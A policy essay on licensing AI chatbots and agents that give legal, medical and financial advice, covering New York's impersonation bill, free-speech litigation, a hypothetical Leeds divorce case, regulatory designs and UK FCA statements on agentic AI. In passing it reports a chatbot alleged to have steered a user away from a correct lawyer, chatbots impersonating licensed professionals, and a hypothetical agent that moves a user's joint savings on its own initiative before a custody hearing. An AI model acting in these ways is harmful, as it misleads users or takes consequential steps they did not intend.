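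In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, Gonzalez (2026) defended her bill by saying that chatbots that invent a licence should face the same standard as people who do. That argument supports a ban on impersonation, but her bill went much further. Bloomberg Law's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* pointed out that a company could be liable even if its chatbot never claimed to have a licence. In *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)*, the Business Council of New York State supported the aim of stopping impersonation but opposed the bill as overbroad. A New York State Bar Association committee backed the bill in *Memo in Support S7263 A6545* (2026).

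As amended, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) forbids operators from knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a licensed professional. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. An operator is not liable if a user deliberately bypassed its safeguards. The amendment shifts the bill from protecting legal and medical work towards protecting professional titles. The bill targets conduct like that alleged in Pennsylvania's suit against Character Technologies, although New York would have to prove that the company knew about the impersonation. It would probably not cover a chatbot that helped someone like Dela Torre without calling itself a lawyer.

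The Senate sent the bill to its Rules Committee on 5 June (LegiScan, *NY S07263*, 2025), and it was still there in September. The bill lapses when the legislature's two-year term ends this month, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in January.

### The free-speech objection

A narrow law against impersonation is easier to defend under the US Constitution than a ban on unlicensed advice. The objection to such a ban has five steps:

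1. Advice consists of words, so a ban on giving advice restricts speech.
2. Speech keeps its ordinary protection when the speaker is a professional or the subject belongs to a licensed profession.
3. A ban on legal advice applies because of what the speaker says, which makes it content-based.
4. A content-based ban must pass strict scrutiny, meaning that the state has to show it is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest.
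5. States could protect clients with less, such as short training courses or clear warnings, so the ban fails.

The Supreme Court largely accepted the second step in *NIFLA v Becerra* (2018), a case about notices that California required pregnancy centres to display. It refused to treat professional speech as a separate category with weaker protection, but it left states free to regulate professional conduct even when the regulation incidentally burdens speech.

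*Upsolve v James* tests the other steps. Upsolve, a non-profit, wants to train non-lawyer volunteers to give free advice to New Yorkers facing debt-collection lawsuits. Defendants can reply on a one-page state form with boxes for common defences. Volunteers would follow a 12-page guide that lists questions to ask about each defence and explains when to tick the box. In 2022 a federal judge applied strict scrutiny and allowed the programme to go ahead. In September 2025 a federal appeals court (Second Circuit, 2025) agreed that New York was regulating speech but held that the ban was content-neutral. It was therefore subject to intermediate scrutiny, a milder test that allows a state to choose a stricter rule than it needs.

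Kaplan then dismissed the case in March 2026. He reasoned that Upsolve could publish its whole guide online, and that New York prohibited only individual advice, which people are most likely to rely on. He accepted that less demanding training might also protect clients, but said the choice belonged to the legislature. He gave little weight to Upsolve's promise of reliable advice, because the law has to deal with everyone who might offer such a service. The Institute for Justice (2026), which represents Upsolve, objected that on this reasoning no evidence could ever show that a licensing law like New York's restricts too much speech.

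The third step matters most. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank supporting Upsolve's appeal, observes that a volunteer may discuss financial strategies for managing a debt but commits a crime by explaining the debt's legal implications. The ban does seem to depend on the topic. New York's best answer is that the ban applies whatever the volunteer recommends. It can also cite the Supreme Court's 2022 holding that a rule is not content-based merely because officials must read a message to apply it.

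On 30 March the Supreme Court declined to review the Second Circuit's decision (Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group's Free Speech Suit* (2026)). The next day it decided *Chiles v Salazar*, about a licensed counsellor whom Colorado had barred from trying to change young clients' sexual orientation or gender identity. By eight votes to one, the court rejected the state's argument that it was regulating conduct, and required strict scrutiny for talk therapy, according to Haynes Boone's *Supreme Court Holds Strict Scrutiny Applies to Colorado Conversion Therapy Law* (2026).

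A critic writing for SCOTUSblog asked whether states can still effectively regulate any professional speech. *Chiles* strengthens the first two steps, but it doesn't settle *Upsolve*, because Colorado let counsellors express only one of two views to clients, while New York bans unlicensed advice whether it is to fight a claim or to pay it. The critic also noted that the *Chiles* majority pointed to malpractice suits as a remedy for harmful advice, which helps Upsolve argue that a licence is unnecessary. However, Upsolve's clients would have to sign an agreement that neither the volunteer nor the programme accepts liability.

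A chatbot company that made the free-speech argument would also have to establish that its model's output is speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept this at an early stage of a case against Character Technologies. The company could also rely on its users' right to receive information. It would still have to address the distinction between a published guide and individual advice, which is much like the one the Supreme Court drew for investment newsletters in *Lowe v SEC*. Upsolve's guide is close to a decision tree. New York lets anyone print it but doesn't let a volunteer apply it to a debtor's answers, which is what a program that used the guide to advise debtors would be doing.

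### Access to justice

Upsolve's practical argument is that most people sued over debts get no legal help. Participants in FTC discussions in 2009 estimated that between 60% and 95% of these defendants lose by default, usually because they never respond. In its complaint, Upsolve puts the default rate in New York at roughly 70% to 90%. It also alleges that more than 90% of defendants have no lawyer and that many of the claims are for debts people have already paid or never owed. The Cato Institute adds that lawyers pushed for bans on unauthorised practice to limit competition.

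People without lawyers are already using AI. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of court filings by people representing themselves. The figure is approximate because AI-detection software makes mistakes, but it has risen every year since ChatGPT's release.

Defenders of the ban reply that clients cannot judge legal advice before they rely on it and that courts may not let them undo the result. Kaplan said that an untrained adviser could damage a client's legal rights or ignore a conflict of interest. If Nippon's account is right, Dela Torre's case shows another danger, because the chatbot encouraged her to dismiss a lawyer who had given her correct advice.

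How much harm a bad answer does depends on what the person would have done without it. Suppose debt collectors sue 200 New Yorkers who have a good defence but would default without help. If a chatbot helps 150 of them file a proper answer and misleads the other 50, most of the 50 are no worse off, because they would have lost anyway. But a defendant who never properly received the court papers can ask a judge to set aside a default judgment on that ground, and she loses the objection if she files an answer without raising it. A chatbot that didn't ask how the papers reached her could therefore leave her worse off than if she had done nothing.

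Such risks justify some control over automated legal advice, but requiring a full law licence is a poor way to regulate help with a one-page form. A state could authorise a service for that form alone, require it to ask about each defence, and have lawyers check a sample of the completed answers. It could also make the provider carry insurance, so that the defendant who lost her objection would have someone to claim against. This authorisation would not cover advice on reopening a settled disability claim, where the person has more to lose and usually needs to hear that the case is over.

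## Can licensing carry over to general-purpose agents?

A service authorised for a single debt form can keep to that form, but a general-purpose assistant answers whatever its user asks next, and people's problems rarely fall within one profession.

Suppose a 44-year-old mother of two in Leeds is separating from her husband. She earns £32,000 a year and takes sertraline, an antidepressant. Selling the house would leave £240,000 after the mortgage, and her husband's pension pot is worth the same. In one evening she asks an AI assistant whether to take a share of the pension, whether she can keep the house, whether she will get custody of the children, and whether to stop the sertraline before the court hearing.

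### Which regulators would have a claim

| Her question | England | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Take a share of the pension? | The FCA, if the reply recommends where to invest her share | The attorney general, for legal advice; the SEC or the state, for investment advice |
| Keep the house? | The FCA, if the reply recommends a particular mortgage | The attorney general; the state's mortgage regulator, if the company arranges a loan |
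| Custody? | Probably nobody, unless the company conducts the case or calls itself a solicitor | The attorney general |
| Stop sertraline? | The medicines and devices regulator, if the company intends the software for medical use | The state, for unlicensed medical practice; the FDA, if the software is a device |

In England, anyone may give most of the advice in this conversation. The law does not restrict general legal advice to qualified lawyers, and the Medical Act 1983 makes it a crime to pose as a registered doctor but not to give an opinion about a drug. The FCA has the clearest claim to jurisdiction, though it regards general-purpose assistants as outside its remit. In New York, the same replies might amount to practising two professions without a licence, if a court accepted that a company can practise them through software.

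Some regulators have an interest in the whole conversation. Data protection law covers what she discloses about her health, and consumer law covers what the company claims about its product. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) notes that one AI retail assistant could concern all four British regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): the FCA and those for competition, data protection and communications. None of them regulates lawyers or medicines, so even their combined remit would miss half of what she asked. Mills recommended that the forum consider how to involve other regulators when AI crosses its members' boundaries.

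### Where the subjects run together

Suppose a woman in an English court dispute over where her children will live wants to stop taking sertraline, an antidepressant, because she is afraid the judge will hold it against her. The court decides based on the children's welfare, so depression that responds to treatment is unlikely to count for much by itself, but a relapse just before the hearing might. In a 2021 trial, Gemma Lewis and colleagues followed 478 British patients on long-term antidepressants who felt well enough to consider stopping. Within a year, 56% of those who came off the drug had relapsed, compared with 39% of those who stayed on it. An assistant that gave her only medical information would miss the legal misunderstanding behind her question, but if it gave her only legal information, she might stop the drug without medical help.

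The house and the pension are just as hard to separate. If she took a quarter of the £240,000 pension tax-free and paid 20% tax on the rest, it would be worth £204,000, and she couldn't touch it until she was 57. On those figures, the house is the better side of what looks like an even swap, though taking it would leave her with none of his pension to live on in old age. Her chance of getting the house depends partly on the children, because a court dividing a couple's property must give first consideration to the welfare of any child under 18. She also needs a lender to accept her alone, which depends on her job and therefore on her health.

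Human professionals deal with this by referring clients to one another. Her solicitor would send her to a GP about the sertraline and perhaps to a pensions expert. Each sees part of the problem, and she has to relay the facts between them.

### The argument for a licence

The case for licensing the assistant has six premises:

1. Bad advice can do enough harm to justify control before anyone relies on it.
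2. A regulator can define a scope of practice for the system.
3. Competence that the system shows at entry predicts its later conduct.
4. The law can make someone answer for the advice.
5. The threat of sanctions changes what that person or company does.
6. The harm that licensing prevents outweighs the loss of cheap advice.

If all six hold, a company should need a licence to offer her the assistant. The legal scholar Claudia Haupt laid a foundation for this reasoning in a 2019 essay on artificial professional advice. Clients who cannot judge a professional's advice cannot judge it when it comes from AI either.

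### Harm that nobody can undo

Critics of advance controls such as licensing would leave the rare disaster to the courts, because an answer harms nobody until someone acts on it. They can add that assistants have answered professional questions for years and nobody has produced a good estimate of how often the answers do damage. They can also argue that a ban might only send people back to search engines.

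Compensation works for losses that money can repair. An English court can change maintenance payments later, but it will rarely reopen a pension-sharing order that has taken effect, and it cannot give a parent back the year in which the children settled with the other parent. Prevention has a real advantage in the last two cases. The advantage is much smaller if the assistant gives a muddled account of what a pension-sharing order is, because the user will probably discover the mistake before signing anything.

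The premise about harm therefore supports controlling recommendations that lead to steps she cannot undo, which are far fewer than all the things an assistant might tell her about divorce. Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026), a law firm's account of the Mills Review, describes how firms might draw a similar distinction internally, by automating routine tasks that are easy to reverse and keeping stronger human control over valuable ones.

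### Drawing a scope of practice

If a licence defined the assistant's scope by subject, her question about sertraline and the hearing would fall under both medicine and law. An assistant licensed in only one could answer just half of it.

A regulator could instead define a licence's scope by the kinds of recommendation it allows. Family doctors work roughly this way. They often hear about divorces and debts, but they don't tell patients which court order to seek. An assistant's licence might let it discuss any subject but bar it from telling people to start, stop or change a prescribed drug, to give up pension rights, or to accept or reject a settlement. It could still explain that courts give more weight to how a parent copes than to her prescriptions, warn her that stopping a drug suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms, and urge her to see her GP first.

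The provider would need software to recognise the forbidden recommendations, and that software would miss some of them and block some harmless replies. Suppose a filter catches 95% of forbidden recommendations and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless replies, and its mistakes are independent. If the assistant drafts four forbidden recommendations during the evening, the filter has an 81% chance of catching them all. If it also drafts 40 harmless replies, the filter has a 55% chance of blocking at least one. A stricter filter would miss fewer forbidden recommendations but block more harmless replies. The assistant could also influence her without recommending anything, for example by describing three parents who kept the house and were glad they did. A regulator can therefore draw only a rough scope of practice for a general assistant.

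### What an entry test can predict

Haupt describes a profession as a knowledge community, whose members share methods of reasoning and standards for judging whether advice is sound. A medical board can assess a doctor because its members belong to the doctor's knowledge community. No such community covers this woman's whole problem. Family lawyers, pension experts and psychiatrists could each approve the assistant in their own field without anyone testing whether it notices that a question about a drug comes from a fear about custody.

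Testing cases that span two fields would take a lot of work. Twenty fields make 190 pairs. If a regulator wanted 3,000 failure-free conversations for each pair, enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1%, it would need 570,000 in total. The provider might well release a new version before reviewers had finished marking them.

Tom Baker and Benedict Dellaert gave the best answer to this in their 2018 article on regulating robo-advice across the financial services industry. They warned that automated advisers would not necessarily be honest or competent, since people design them, and that automation creates risks of scale that human advisers do not. But they also pointed out that the economies of scale that make automated advice cheap apply to checking it. A £1 million examination would be too expensive for one human adviser, but for an assistant with five million users it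 costs 20p per user. They wanted regulators to develop the expertise to examine a service's algorithms, its data and the way it presents choices.

Even so, an entry test predicts little about a model that changes every few months. A regulator can afford to keep testing the system, with mixed cases in the sample, so that the licence certifies its recent performance.

### Finding someone to answer

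When a bank's assistant runs on another company's model and uses a third company's software, customers may not know whom to blame. Freshfields reports that 67% of people in the research for Mills were highly concerned about a lack of protection if AI in financial services went wrong.

The mother in Leeds is a simpler case because she used one company's app under that company's name. Parliament could make the company answerable for what the app tells her, as Australian law already does for personal financial advice from a computer program. This would not work if she ran an open-weight model on her own laptop, because she would be the only deployer and the developer could not see the conversation or withdraw the model.

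In *Licensing AI Agents*, Misra (2024) proposed that a licensed human professional should always be responsible for an AI agent's work. The agent would have to pass tests of competence and ethics for its profession and renew its certification periodically. It would send uncertain cases to a human, and supervisors would audit its decisions and could intervene.

If supervisors had to read every conversation, one that covered medical, legal and financial questions would need a doctor, a lawyer and a financial adviser. Even if one person could review each conversation in five minutes, an assistant that held a million of them a day would need about 12,000 reviewers working seven hours each. Supervision looks more practical if supervisors only audit samples. They would then be responsible for the quality of the system and not for the advice each user received, much as a responsible manager is at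 an Australian robo-adviser.

### Sanctions against an assistant that everyone uses

A regulator that suspended a general assistant over bad pension answers would also cut off the students, programmers and small businesses who use it for other things. The provider knows this, so it may not take a threat of suspension seriously. It could also threaten to leave a small country whose regulator asked for too much.

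An order to stop one kind of recommendation is a more credible threat. A regulator would have far less reason to hesitate if it could require the company to stop recommending pension transfers by Friday and leave everything else running. The order would be only as effective as the filter that enforced it, but the regulator could check compliance from outside by asking the assistant about pension transfers. The argument for licensing is therefore stronger when it concerns particular functions, for sanctions as well as for scope.

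### The value of cheap advice

The argument depends most on the premise about access, which also has the weakest evidence. Few British consumers take regulated financial advice, so the realistic alternative to a chatbot is often no adviser. Mills found that one in five adults is already open to letting AI make decisions for them, and that demand is strongest in debt, pensions and investments, where mistakes are expensive.

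Suppose the assistant's help is worth £500 to each separating parent who uses it, and a serious mistake costs £20,000. Without a licence, 2% of users suffer one. Mistakes therefore cost £400 per user on average, so the assistant leaves users £100 better off on average. A licensing scheme cuts serious mistakes to 0.5%, adds £20 per user in costs and drives half the users away. Those who stay gain an average of £380 each, or £190 when averaged over the original group. This is more than the £100 gain without a licence, so the scheme is worth having even though it halves access.

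If the unlicensed assistant had made serious mistakes only 1% of the time, users would have gained £300 on average. If a licensing scheme again removed three quarters of the mistakes, the half of users who remained would gain an average of £430, or £215 across the original group, so the public would be worse off. The case for a licence can therefore depend on whether the error rate is 1% or 2%, and nobody has a reliable figure for conversations like hers.

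The severity of a mistake matters as much as how often mistakes happen. If the assistant misdescribes a court form and a user wastes an afternoon, hardly any licence that deterred users would do more good than harm. If a mistake leads her to give up a pension, even a fairly burdensome licence might. The argument for licensing therefore works for a short list of recommendations with serious consequences, provided that someone keeps testing them, but not for the assistant as a whole.

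### Five designs for one conversation

Under **per-domain licensing**, the assistant would have to qualify separately in medicine, law, investments and mortgages. This would extend the American proposals for medical AI to every profession. If the assistant lacked only the medical licence, it would have to stop answering the user's question about sertraline at the point where its knowledge of custody law would be most useful to her. Several authorities would review each new version, and the company could not release it until the slowest had approved it. In England, Parliament would first have to reserve for licence holders work that anyone may now do.

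**Regulators could license only the deployer**, as they already do with robo-advisers and Garfield.Law. A firm could build a divorce service on a general model, employ a solicitor and a qualified financial adviser, and be accountable to its clients for the whole service. That might be the best service available to someone going through a divorce, but the firm's licence would not protect her if she consulted the general assistant instead, whose provider denies that it is in the business of advising.

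**Registration of the model provider, with duties in every domain.** The company would register, without sitting an exam, before offering an assistant to the public. It would then owe every user the same basic duties, whatever the subject. It might have to test the assistant on mixed conversations, report serious failures, handle complaints and keep its own commercial interests out of the assistant's answers. The EU's AI Act already puts duties on providers of general-purpose models, but they mainly concern documentation, copyright and large-scale risks, not the quality of advice to one person. One clear strength of provider registration is that somebody would be responsible for the sertraline question as she asked it.

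**Handing over to licensed services.** The assistant would explain the law and the options, then send her to a GP about the drug, a solicitor about the settlement and an authorised adviser about the pension. The GP is free, but she may not be able to afford the solicitor or the adviser. Mills recommended exploring a free public-interest AI service that would direct people to debt advice, pensions guidance and ways to complain. That service could take some of these referrals.

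A handover also loses the links between her questions unless it includes the facts that connect them. If the summary sent to the GP omits the hearing, the GP may treat her request as an ordinary one. If the provider earns a fee for each referral, it also has a reason to refer more people.

**With no licence**, the provider would display disclaimers, and she would rely on consumer law and lawsuits for protection. She would get all her answers the same evening. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law. Lewis Silkin notes that the CMA published guidance in March 2026 for businesses that deploy AI agents. The CMA could use its powers to punish a false claim about the assistant's reliability. Those powers would be less useful for recovering a pension, because she would normally have to sue, prove that the company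 had been careless and show that she would otherwise have chosen differently.

| Design | Coverage | Cost | Access | Who answers to her | Protection of incumbents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence per domain | Poor where subjects mix | Very high | Falls sharply | The holder of each licence | High: professions shape the tests, and only large developers can afford them |
| Deployer licence | Complete at a licensed service, none elsewhere | Moderate, and the system exists | Unchanged for general assistants | The licensed firm | Moderate |
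| Provider registration | The whole conversation | Moderate, but needs a new authority | Mostly preserved | The provider | Moderate: large developers can comply more easily |
| Handover | Good for decisions that trigger it | Low for providers, high for users who pay | Explanations stay cheap, recommendations may not | The licensed service, once it takes over | High: professions gain customers |
| No licence | Everything, but thinly | Low | Highest | The provider, if she can prove her case | Low |

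Provider registration combined with handover for a few irreversible decisions seems to suit her best. The provider's duties would cover work that belongs to no single profession, and a licensed person or service would check the irreversible decisions. She would still have to pay for some of those checks, and the list of decisions that trigger a handover would need protection from professions that wanted to lengthen it. Britain also has no obvious body to keep the register. The DRCF brings four regulators together but has no powers of its own.

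### Loyalty without a licence

The duty to keep commercial interests out of the answers owes much to Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer who argued in 2016 that some online companies are "information fiduciaries". These companies know a lot about their users, who know little about the companies but have to trust them. Balkin thought the companies should therefore owe duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, as doctors and lawyers do, but narrower ones suited to their services. Above all, a company should not win people's trust and then use what it has learned against them. Under such a duty, an assistant that knows a woman is afraid of losing her home could not steer her towards a lender in return for a referral fee.

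Lina Khan and David Pozen published the best-known critique in 2019. They doubted that a company's directors could serve users loyally while owing duties to shareholders who profit when the company exploits those users. They also thought Balkin's duties were too vague to change much, and feared that legislators would adopt them instead of structural measures against dominant platforms.

Khan and Pozen were writing mainly about companies that live on targeted advertising. A provider that charges a subscription has less reason to betray its users, though it may still prefer to keep a user talking when she ought to ring her GP. But Mills expects referral arrangements, paid placement and preferential routing to spread as AI takes over more of what consumers do, and Khan and Pozen's critique applies fully to an assistant that earns money in those ways.

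Specific prohibitions would deal with the vagueness. A legislature could ban payment for recommending a product to someone who has described her own circumstances, and the use of health details in advertising. It would still have to address market power separately, because a large company can absorb the cost of such rules more easily than a newcomer. Loyalty also does not guarantee competence, so an assistant with no conflict of interest could still tell her to stop the sertraline.

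### When the assistant acts

So far she has only received answers, but she might also let the assistant use her bank account, her email and the app that orders her prescriptions. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* describes this as a shift from a tool to an agent that acts on a user's behalf, planning and carrying out a series of steps.

Actions are easier to license than advice. A payment or a court filing happens at a definite moment and leaves a record, and the law already defines many of these activities. Most actions also pass through an institution that can refuse them, such as a bank, a court or a pharmacy. But an agent that acts for a client removes the pause between advice and action, when the client might have changed her mind.

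The FCA is planning a framework for such agents, and Mills set out what it would need.

| Part | The problem in Britain now | What a framework could give her |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Nobody keeps a register of agent operators, and a firm cannot tell a real agent from an impostor | Her bank could check who runs the agent and that it acts for her |
| Delegated authority | Open banking, the system for sharing account data, expects a person to click "approve" | A mandate with limits, an end date and a way to cancel it |
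| Execution | Payment rules assume that a human approves each payment | Payments within the mandate without a fresh approval each time |
| Accountability | It is unclear who bears a loss that an outside company's agent causes | Rules on who pays if the agent goes wrong |
| Audit | Regulators see only what private platforms choose to disclose | A trail of what the agent did, on whose authority and with what result |

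Payments firms and suppliers of business identity systems are already developing their own ways to verify agents, without waiting for the regulator. Mills warns that these do not work with one another. If that continues, users' protection will depend on the rules of whichever platform they use. He also expects banks that can't tell who will bear a loss to make users confirm every step themselves, which would remove most of the reason for having an agent.

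Mills offered the FCA four ways to develop common rules. It could write a protocol for trusted agents, build standards into Open Finance (its programme for sharing data across financial products), work through international bodies, or join other regulators in a protocol for the whole economy. He recommended Open Finance, but said that AI may spread faster than the programme matures. Only the economy-wide protocol could also cover solicitors and pharmacies, and he recognised that it might exceed the FCA's powers.

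In 2025 Tobin South and colleagues proposed building such credentials by extending the standards behind ordinary web logins, so that an agent can prove who authorised it and within what limits. Feng and colleagues, whose five levels of autonomy Mills borrowed, also proposed "autonomy certificates". An independent body would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its capabilities and setting. Such a certificate is closer to a licence than an identity check is, because somebody has to examine the agent first. The certificate could allow her agent to pay household bills unsupervised but require her approval for anything to do with the divorce.

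### A valid mandate can still produce a bad decision

Suppose she lets the agent transfer up to £5,000 at a time between accounts she can use. The week before the hearing, it moves £5,000 from the couple's joint savings into an account in her name, because it has read that husbands sometimes empty joint accounts. The bank checks the agent's identity, the mandate and the limit, and finds no problem. But the judge may see the transfer as an attempt to put money out of her husband's reach, which could hurt her case.

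Every check in Mills's framework would have passed, because the checks establish that she authorised the agent to act, and she had. Whether the transfer was wise is a question about advice, and the answer depends on family law as much as on banking. A framework for delegation therefore cannot replace the duties a financial adviser or solicitor would owe her, although its records would help her prove what went wrong.

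### The FCA's November statement

The FCA's statement on agentic AI, published on 24 November 2026, moves some way towards licensing by function. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the regulator is most concerned about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. A company that calls itself a technology provider may still need authorisation if its agent does these things. Activities that may require authorisation include payment services, credit broking, financial promotions and financial advice. The FCA said it would use its powers against unauthorised services if necessary.

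Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) adds that a company may have to reassess whether it needs authorisation as its product develops, since an app that starts by presenting information can gain functions that require it. This is in tension with the FCA's view in March that nobody has set up general-purpose tools to help with financial decisions, because a provider that connects its assistant to users' bank accounts and lets it arrange loans has plainly set it up to do so.

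The position on advice is less clear. According to Albu, the FCA acknowledged that authorisation can be a complex question where a language model relies on personalised context, and said that Parliament sets the boundary. An assistant that moves the mother's savings therefore seems more likely to need permission than one that persuades her to move them herself, even if she loses the same amount.

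Authorised firms also have to prepare for customers who send agents to deal with them. The FCA expects firms to work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do and how the customer can get help. Firms should also consider whether to accept payment instructions from agents, and what liabilities they would take on by doing so. Business Quarter reports that separate guidance for consumers describes several ways to delegate, including approving each transaction and letting the agent work within preset limits. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 30 November 2026) reports that the regulator also outlined good and poor practice for firms and said that agents need clear limits.

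If the mother in Leeds had been asked to approve each transaction, she would probably have stopped the £5,000 transfer, provided she had paused to consider how a judge would see it. Preset limits did not stop it. A limit based on what the money is for could work better, such as a rule that the agent may pay bills from the joint account but not move savings.

The FCA's leaders have given mixed signals about whether new rules will follow. In March, Payment Expert (2026) reported that the regulator would consider whether payments made by agents required changes to regulation. In April, Rusu (2026), in *Supporting fintech in the next phase of innovation*, said that agentic commerce, in which agents shop and pay for people, needed "a fundamentally new approach". In June, the FCA's chief executive, Rathi (2026), told an industry audience in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* that legislation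 "will never keep up", and that the FCA had intervened in "buy now, pay later" lending during the six or so years it took to come under regulation. This was part of the reasoning behind the FCA's position by October, when it had ruled out pressing for AI legislation.

That precedent is encouraging up to a point. In 2022, while those lenders were still largely unregulated, the FCA used consumer law to make several of them change unfair contract terms. It could do the same with an AI provider's terms. But consumer law gives the FCA much less control over an assistant's advice, because the advice is different for every user, whereas a contract term is a fixed text that lawyers can review quickly.

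The next step is an Agentic Policy Sprint, which will bring together firms, technology companies and policymakers. The FCA is also working with the other members of the DRCF. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement of 30 October, sets out how existing law applies to personal AI agents. On 16 November the same regulators wrote to ministers about their work and what they expect of companies (DRCF, 2026). Their remits cover an agent that moves a user's savings and the data it uses to do so. If the agent also cancelled her repeat prescription because she had mentioned wanting to stop taking the medicine, she would need a regulator outside the DRCF.
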